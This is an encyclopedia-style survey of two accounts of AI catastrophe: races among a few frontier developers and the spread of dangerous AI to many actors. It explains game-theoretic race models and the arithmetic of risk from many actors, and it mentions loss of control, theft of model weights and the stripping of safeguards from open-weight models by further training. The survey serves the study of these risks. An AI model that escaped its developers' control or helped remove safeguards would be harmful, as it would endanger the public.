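# AI races between a few developers and the spread of dangerous AI to many actors

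## Two accounts of where the danger comes from

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe give two main accounts of how it would begin. The first is a race among a few frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to build the most capable systems. Each gains by reaching new capabilities before its rivals, and so has a motive to spend less on safety. The second is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability from the developers who first had it to many others, including criminals, terrorists and people who are merely careless. People who fear a race will want the leading developers to slow down or cooperate, while people who fear proliferation will want them to guard what they have built. These aims can conflict. For example, a company that publishes its best model weakens its rivals' position but also makes the model available to everyone else.

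### Bergal's essay of 2020

Asya Bergal drew this contrast in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), a few paragraphs written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Bergal described a world in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe kind. Her impression was that this possibility got less attention than failures of incentives among a small number of actors, such as arms races. She called this an intuition and offered no count of papers or funding to support it. She also asked readers whether the many-builder case deserved to be taken seriously.

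She thought the case especially likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software holds back progress more than computing power ("compute") does. Anyone can copy a program, while few can copy a data centre.
- The compute within an individual's reach grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
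- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it. Nobody then holds a large lead.

Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning as it looked in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected one another to publish, and a laboratory that stopped publishing would find it harder to recruit.

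The condition about software looked doubtful a few years later. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, describes a "Big Compute" paradigm in which the best models come from huge, visible and very expensive clusters of chips, so regulators need to watch only a few companies. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of compute spent on training as a trigger for closer scrutiny. This gives Bergal's impression some support, at least on regulation. But Kembery argues that the paradigm may not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Access to compute can therefore determine who reaches an ability first but do little to stop others from reaching it some years later.

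Bergal added a second scenario, in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world against the unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. The outcome then depends mainly on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and a careful winner changes little. Much of the worry about races assumes instead that the outcome depends on who wins and how careful they were.

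Her title echoes a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. A vulnerable world is, roughly, one where civilisation will almost certainly be devastated once technology reaches a certain level. Bostrom's examples cover both accounts. In one, home biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions. In another, new weapons set off arms races in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. An online outline, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, gives his labels for the two types as "easy nukes" and "safe first strike".

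### From rivalry to catastrophe

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the race account for the United States and China. In this account, the race begins with the belief that the first country to build AGI, and perhaps soon afterwards a superintelligence far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others. Whether or not it is true, this belief leads each government to fear coming second and to press its developers to hurry.

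Haste then weakens safety work in several ways. Researchers have less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Money and staff move away from safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise a project and for rivals to share what they know about safety, and programmers may loosen restraints on their systems. Building AGI without regard for safety is also faster than building it safely, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a developer who skips the precautions may build it first.

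Companies competing for profit can take the place of states in this chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes both developers and "state-like actors" in its entry on "competitive dynamics". The entry describes them deploying AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. A government can impose the same safety rules on all the companies in its territory, but no authority can easily do that to rival states.

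The chain can end in loss of control, where developers cannot stop an AI system that causes harm by pursuing ends they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's national security policy proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that officials who regard falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

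A race could also end in war, even if safety research succeeds. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals may both expect to win a fight. Military automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that sees its rival about to pull ahead permanently may prefer to attack early. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would do this, including that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

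A race could also end in a seizure of power. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for a position so strong that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. A faction within the winning state could use the same system to install a dictatorship there. This scenario assumes that alignment work has succeeded and the AI does what its owners want.

The first link is open to question. Rendall and colleagues themselves think it is far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could bring one about.

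### From one developer to many users

In the proliferation account, one developer first builds a model with a dangerous ability, at great expense. Others can then get the same ability in three ways.

Other actors can later build an equally capable model for less money. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), policy researcher Helen Toner writes that the cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of matching any level of performance already reached falls dramatically. Kembery adds that people can augment an existing model after its training, or spread the training over scattered computers, where regulators are less likely to notice it.

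Other actors can copy an AI model, most easily if it is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download, run and modify its weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also publish essentials such as the training code and data under a permissive licence. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's computers, so the company can monitor requests, refuse them, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Developers can also copy a model indirectly through distillation, in which they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" without needing access to the teacher's weights.

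Actors can also steal the weights of a closed model. They would then have one of the most capable systems in existence and no commercial reputation to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Releasing a model's weights is permanent, because anyone who kept a copy can put it back up after hosting sites take it down. Users can strip out safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples. A release in one country also reaches all the others, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem. But open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and let users keep sensitive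 data on their own machines.

Most people who gain access will do nothing terrible with it, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The last step in the account is that a few malicious or reckless people are enough if the ability is dangerous enough. Much of the argument rests on that condition, which depends on how much AI helps a person who also needs materials, money and practical skill.

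The race account and the proliferation account both assume that safe AI is slower or more expensive to build than unsafe AI, which is the first premise on Bergal's list. If safe AI were as quick and cheap to build, a racing developer would gain nothing by cutting corners, and careless builders would have little reason to make the unsafe kind. Deliberate misuse would remain, because a person who wants to do harm has no interest in the safe version, even if it costs less.

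### Number of actors and kind of harm

The question of how many actors hold the dangerous system is easily confused with the question of whether the harm comes from someone's deliberate misuse or from loss of control.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actors** | The winner of a race uses its AI to dominate other states, or a faction uses it to seize power at home. | A frontier developer in a hurry builds a system that it cannot stop. |
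| **Many actors** | A terrorist group uses a copied model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. | One of very many builders makes an unsafe AGI without meaning to. |

War between rivals fits neither column well, because fear of the other side's lead could start one before anyone had misused an AI system or lost control of it. The number of developers can also fall between "few" and "many". A 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, cited by Rendall and colleagues, found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, which is more than two rivals but far fewer than everyone with a good computer. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

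Bergal's essay belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The danger it describes doesn't require terrorists or bad intentions, because its builders make unsafe AGI simply because that is the kind they are able to make. Most later writing about proliferation belongs one cell to the left. Hendrycks and colleagues direct their nonproliferation measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and treat loss of control as a separate threat. Toner says explicitly that her argument does not cover AI takeover. She also reports that some advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to worry about takeover at least as much as misuse, but talk about terrorists because that concern sounds more respectable.

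The two accounts need different evidence. An experiment on whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus is relevant to misuse by many actors, but provides almost no evidence about Bergal's case. To assess her case, we would need to know how hard it is to build AGI safely and how long only a few actors would know how to build it unsafely.

### Moving and fixed targets

Toner also distinguishes two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time, whatever they can do. One example is limiting how many players can build the clusters that train the best models. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Few actors work at the frontier because it keeps moving and so stays expensive, whereas a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, which increases the number of people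 to watch.

Policies against racing mostly target the frontier, while policies against terrorist misuse target fixed capabilities. In Bergal's case, the first dangerous AGI would at first be at the frontier, where only a few rich developers could afford it. If its cost then fell as the cost of earlier abilities has, it would become a fixed capability like any other.

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, since defenders with the newest models could hold off attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases. It fails in Bergal's scenario, where a safe AGI arrives first but protects nobody.

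### Vertical and horizontal proliferation

Writers on AI borrow much of this vocabulary from nuclear policy, where "proliferation" has two senses. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that do not have them. Vertical proliferation is the expansion or improvement of existing nuclear arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* mentions only improvement. A race between frontier developers resembles the vertical kind, and the spread of AI to small actors (individuals, criminal or terrorist groups, small firms and weak states) resembles the horizontal kind. In debates about AI, "proliferation" alone usually means the horizontal kind.

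The parallel with nuclear proliferation is loose. Horizontal proliferation in the classic sense adds states, which have territory and can therefore expect retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists observes that ordinary deterrence fails against a terrorist organisation, which has no territory to threaten. A new nuclear state also has to produce or acquire the material for every bomb, whereas a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. Toner makes the nuclear case more like AI by imagining that a small bomb needed less and less uranium and enrichment over time. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

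## Mathematical models of a race between a few developers

In the race account, developers who would all prefer a safe outcome still cut corners, because each fears that the others will. Modellers use game theory to check whether this follows from ordinary self-interest. They list the players, the choices open to each and a payoff for every combination of choices, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show which assumptions lead cautious players to act recklessly, but it can't show how likely a real catastrophe is, because the modellers choose the dangers and rewards themselves.

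### Choosing how safe to be

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out in eight pages. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
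- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, but when μ is low, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety.

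In an example with μ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams start at complete safety with an even chance of winning, and neither knows any capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at the start, so the team's expected utility also rises by about 0.0067. But the change adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

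As the cuts continue, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.75, the gain from another cut is 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005, which equals the loss, so both teams stop cutting. The race then has a one in four chance of ending in disaster.

The general formula for this condition is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Enmity lowers safety because it increases the gain from beating a rival. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own AI unsafe. A team with four rivals has only a one-in-five chance of winning, but each cut in safety still raises that chance by the same amount. Five teams in the example would choose s = 0.3, and the risk would rise from 25 to 70 percent.

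### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues compare that condition with two others. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. It chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which is c/2 in the two-team example, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

When information is public, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It won't do so if the leader's safety is Δ/e or less, where e is enmity, because winning would then be too dangerous to be worthwhile. The leader therefore chooses safety s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

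The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. As μ grows, close races become rare much more slowly than races in which every team is weak, so public information is more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot. When skill matters less and enmity is low, public information can be the safer of the two,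 as in the bottom row.

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. Under private information with μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. The paper calls a race decisive when a small lead improves those odds greatly. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart race less hard, while those who learn that they are close abandon caution. Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. If luck plays a large part, a leader has less reason to sacrifice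 safety for a slightly bigger lead, and openness reduces the risk.

It is hard to say which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low while researchers are still unsure what will work, and rises when they can predict what another unit of effort will achieve. If they are right, a race would become more dangerous as it neared its end.

### Choosing how fast to go

The 2013 model does not represent time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how quickly competing laboratories would pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent, and the rest serves customers.

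In this model, delay gives safety knowledge more months to build up, which reduces the danger at every later stage, but it also means a lab spends longer with a dangerous system. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

Two forces make each lab go faster than the labs would jointly choose. The first is the hazard externality: a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all of them, but each of the N labs accounts for only 1/N of the danger. A lab that speeds up alone therefore adds only 1/N of the danger that all the labs would add by speeding up together, but it keeps the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival. The second force is a contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab improves its odds of winning a prize by arriving before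 the others.

Suppose a lab speeds up enough to arrive one month earlier. Its payoff falls by V/N because of the added danger. It rises by r, the monthly discount rate, because the lab collects its rewards sooner. It also rises by κ(N−1)π/N because of the better odds. Here κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Setting the loss equal to the gains and multiplying by N gives the point at which labs stop speeding up:

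V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

If a rule bound every lab to the same speed, the labs would take all the danger into account and none would gain a head start, so they would accept more delay until V fell to r alone.

Gan uses three labs, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With this κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The right-hand side then adds up to about 8.3 percent a month: 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.50 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for the contest. A racing lab will refuse any month of delay that removes less hazard than that. Under a common rule, the labs would accept a month of delay that removed 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much.

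| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The 7.5 percent is therefore the part of an assumed speed that discounting and the externality do not explain. Nobody has measured it in the AI market.

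The comparisons between rows are more informative than the risk levels themselves, but the comparisons also depend on the inputs. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

In the 75 percent case, removing the contest alone reduces the risk to 12 percent, and removing the externality alone reduces it to 33 percent. The contest and the externality reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

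One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule speed, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Faster racing also offsets part of the benefit of extra safety research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs spend 75 percent on capability instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the safety audits in a White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race. In the model, publishing all capability findings immediately would slow it, because no lab could then get ahead.

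These results depend on whether safety research makes progress during the extra time. If safety knowledge did not grow, V would be negative at every speed in Gan's calibration, because delay would only lengthen the exposure. Neither the racing labs nor a common rule would then slow development. Anyone who doubts that researchers can learn to control advanced AI before it exists has a reason to reject the 69-month figure, even if they accept the rest of the model.

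### Adding more labs

The rise from 53 to 81 percent with the number of labs depends on the assumption, in the main version of Gan's model, that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same whether it has two labs or five. An additional lab therefore affects the outcome only through incentives. Each lab accounts for a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from, so the value a month of delay must reach rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

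Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that every lab's frontier carries a fixed amount of hazard, so each new lab adds danger. Each lab then counts the same amount of its own danger however many rivals it has, and the externality no longer grows with the number of labs. Competition also weakens when there are many labs, because a head start adds fewer percentage points to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is small. By Gan's formula, the required value of a month peaks at about 8.3 percent with three labs and falls to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each lab therefore slows down a little as the number grows beyond three, but total risk still rises across Gan's calculations for one to five labs because there are more labs. Gan presents this as a numerical result for these inputs, without a general proof.

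*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, dividing the industry's fixed total resources among more firms leads the firms to move resources from safety to speed. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

In all three models, adding a few more frontier developers usually makes a race worse. The mechanism differs between the models, which matters when extending the result to many developers. If total danger is fixed, the harm comes from incentives and stops growing once every developer is going as fast as it can, but if each developer adds its own danger, risk can keep growing even when each one is fairly careful.

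### When two tied firms pause

In the models so far, developers choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that can react. At any moment, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time, and it becomes more likely the further capability is ahead.

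A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. They can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how much danger they would meet by racing from that point:

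- Below (1−g)(α−β), they race. Two firms racing together grow their profits faster than two firms pacing together, and the danger is too small to outweigh the difference.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, either outcome can happen. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival who never does.

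With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety, firms race in the first case but can pace in the second. Faster safety research reduces the growth a firm gives up by keeping to the safe speed.

Whether tied firms pause also depends on how far above the safe level they start. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and would be in danger the whole time. Firms might therefore break an agreement that they would have kept if they had made it earlier.

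In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make racing the better response to a rival that races, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

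### Hidden capabilities

AI companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, during which a rival cannot see what a firm has built. In the middle range, firms keep pacing because each expects its rival to start racing as soon as it sees the other accelerate. With a lag, a firm can race unseen and build a lead of L × (1−g) before its rival responds. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), a year of secrecy gives the firm a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development. Pacing therefore survives in the middle range only if the lag is short enough. Pacing is impossible at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and possible at any lag when the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

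This result differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information about rivals is a hazard, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making one final choice. A leader learns how small its margin is, and no one can later reward restraint or punish a breach. In the 2026 model, firms know from the start that they are tied, and they watch what the other one does next, so each can slow down on condition that the other does. In practice, a report on a rival's unreleased models would supply both kinds of information. It could frighten a company that had thought itself well ahead or reassure one that suspected its rival of cheating.

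Even information about what a rival is doing does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can never restart development once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, so both wait. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

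In the same paper's model, removing every rival would limit the danger but not end it. With perfect monitoring, two firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but a profit-seeking monopolist also accepts some risk of disaster.

### Can self-interest favour restraint?

Critics of a halt to superintelligence research often argue that no state would keep to one, because each would do better by racing, whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The 2013 model fixes the payoff of a catastrophe at 0, the same as losing to a rival at maximum enmity. In the 2026 model, the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be any multiple of the value of a safe win.

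For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race whose outcome depends closely on capability, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each prefers to do what the other does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. If the winner takes only 70 percent of the advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are unequal, the leader can also pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

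A government that thinks loss of control could mean human extinction may well put C above 8.9. But in this model, a state that pauses can still win the race to superintelligence, and it causes no catastrophe if it does. Pausing is therefore closer to careful development than to a permanent ban, and it would be less attractive if it meant giving up the prize or carried some danger of its own.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, deploying AGI costs I. With probability π the AGI works safely and is worth V, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. (V is a sum of money here, unlike Gan's V, and π also has a new meaning.) If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first expects πV − (1−π)D − I, and the side that waits expects −(1−π)D because it suffers the same disaster. The disaster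 term cancels, so a player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If I = 1 and π = 0.5, each side will rush to deploy once V exceeds 2. If D is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Raising D to 100 extends the region to 102. A bigger potential disaster therefore deters neither side, and it makes the rush more irrational collectively.

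This gets worse if each side thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, because D then no longer cancels and counts in favour of going first. A developer that fears catastrophe and trusts its own precautions has the strongest reason to hurry.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so restraint does not reduce the risk. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models therefore differ mostly in whether one side's restraint can still change what the other does. Tan's assumption suits the last days before a deployment, when the rival's system is ready, but is less suited to a period of several years, when rivals would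 have time to observe each other and respond.

The gap between rivals also affects their restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind will wait until it has caught up with the leader before deploying a risky technology, provided the two are only moderately hostile or its own capabilities are weak. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a sometimes self-enforcing bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

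### Actors outside the models

All these models give each company or government one set of aims, although people within it, such as a president facing an election or a laboratory's safety staff, may want different things. They include only accidental disasters, not deliberate harm done with AI. Most also count only the players' own gains and losses. Gan's common rule, for example, maximises the labs' joint value and leaves out customers who would wait longer for better AI and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill.

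The models' largest omission is actors outside the race. Each model has a fixed number of players, all of whom can build frontier systems. In the basic 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the leader's technology, so whether another firm is close behind does not affect it. Gan counts hazard only until the most advanced AI arrives and assumes that the danger then ends. These assumptions exclude Bergal's second scenario, in which a careful developer builds safe AGI and someone else builds unsafe AGI soon afterwards.

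Two of the variations come closer to it. In Gan's version, every frontier carries its own hazard. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is at its maximum, two states that know nothing of their capabilities choose half as much safety as before, unless the race was mild enough for complete safety. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but provide only half the protection.

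Neither variation includes small actors. A criminal group with a copied model is not competing for market leadership and may have no stake that a catastrophe would destroy, so a condition such as Gan's does not describe its choices. It would not be a party to a common rule either, and could even gain time from one. Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months, or grows roughly eightfold over 18 months and 2,900-fold over 69 months. If the computing power available to outsiders grew at a similar rate while the leading labs held back, many more people could afford to build a dangerous system by the end of the delay than at the start.

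## Arguments and arithmetic about many independent actors

Race models describe how a few developers influence one another. For a dangerous system that many unconnected people can use, a simpler calculation is a better place to start. Suppose that n actors each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that none of them affects the others. Each avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

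1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, ten actors produce a total risk of about 10 percent, and a hundred produce about 63 percent.

If three frontier developers each run a 20 percent risk, the total risk is about 49 percent. A thousand small actors reach the same total if each runs a risk of 0.07 percent, or about one in 1,500. When each actor's risk is small, the total depends almost entirely on the number of actors multiplied by the risk each one runs, so ten times as many actors raise the total about as much as a tenfold increase in each actor's risk.

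The arithmetic doesn't show whether the danger comes mainly from a few developers or from many actors, but it suggests that the risk from many actors is harder to reduce. If a regulator persuaded three companies to halve their risk, the total would fall from 49 to 27 percent. Achieving the same reduction in the total among a thousand actors would require lowering each actor's risk from one in 1,500 to about one in 3,200, a difference no inspector could measure.

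Danger also builds up over time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts the people or states able to end technical civilisation, E, and gives each the same chance P of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of surviving for about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos put E at about 2 at the time, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. If a new biological technique raised E to 10,000 and P were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years and an even chance of ending within about 700. Sotos thinks E could rise that far quickly, because up to 180,000 people each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

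Nobody knows the true value of P, and it could be very low. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a power law, a curve relating the size of attacks to their frequency, to estimate that a single biological attack has about a 0.000014 chance of killing more than five billion people. At that rate, it would take roughly 50,000 attacks to reach a 50% chance of at least one such disaster. The estimate would no longer hold if new tools made attacks much deadlier.

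### When actors are not independent

The formula fails if the actors share a cause of disaster, or if a few of them are far more dangerous than the rest. In each row below, 100 actors have an average risk of 1 percent:

| How the average of 1 percent arises | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each actor has a separate 1 percent chance | 63% |
| One actor is certain to cause a catastrophe and the other 99 never will | 100% |
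| The technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, each actor has a 10 percent chance | 10% |
| The technology has a 1 percent chance of being so dangerous that everyone who uses it causes a catastrophe | 1% |

Sotos argues that spreading P around its average always shortens a civilisation's expected survival, but this is true only of differences between actors. Those differences raise the total risk, whereas uncertainty about something all the actors share lowers it.

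Deliberate misuse looks more like the second row. Most people would never attempt a massacre, but a very few would try hard, so a calculation based on the average person understates the danger. Bergal's case, in which very many people can build unsafe AGI, looks more like the last two rows. Nearly everyone who uses the easiest way to build AGI will fail in the same way if that method is unsafe, and hardly anyone will if it is safe. Most of the total risk would then come from the first few builders.

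### When the risk per actor depends on how many there are

The value of p can also change as n grows. It may rise among racing developers, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where each team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals. But it may fall among small actors, because the people who gain access last usually have the least money and skill.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a model of biological attacks published in *Health Security*, examines this second effect. An attacker must complete a series of independent steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one. Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, but if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it.

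A small disadvantage at each step of an attack compounds as the number of steps grows. Suppose a strong actor completes each step 90 percent of the time, a weak actor completes it 30 percent of the time, and there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one. If an attack takes ten steps and everyone tries, the strong actor succeeds 35 percent of the time, while the thousand weak actors together average 0.006 successes. If it takes only two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81 percent of the time, while the weak actors together average 90 successes. A tool that lets people skip steps can therefore quickly change who is most dangerous.

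When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers the most, so an AI system that helped with every other step would change little.

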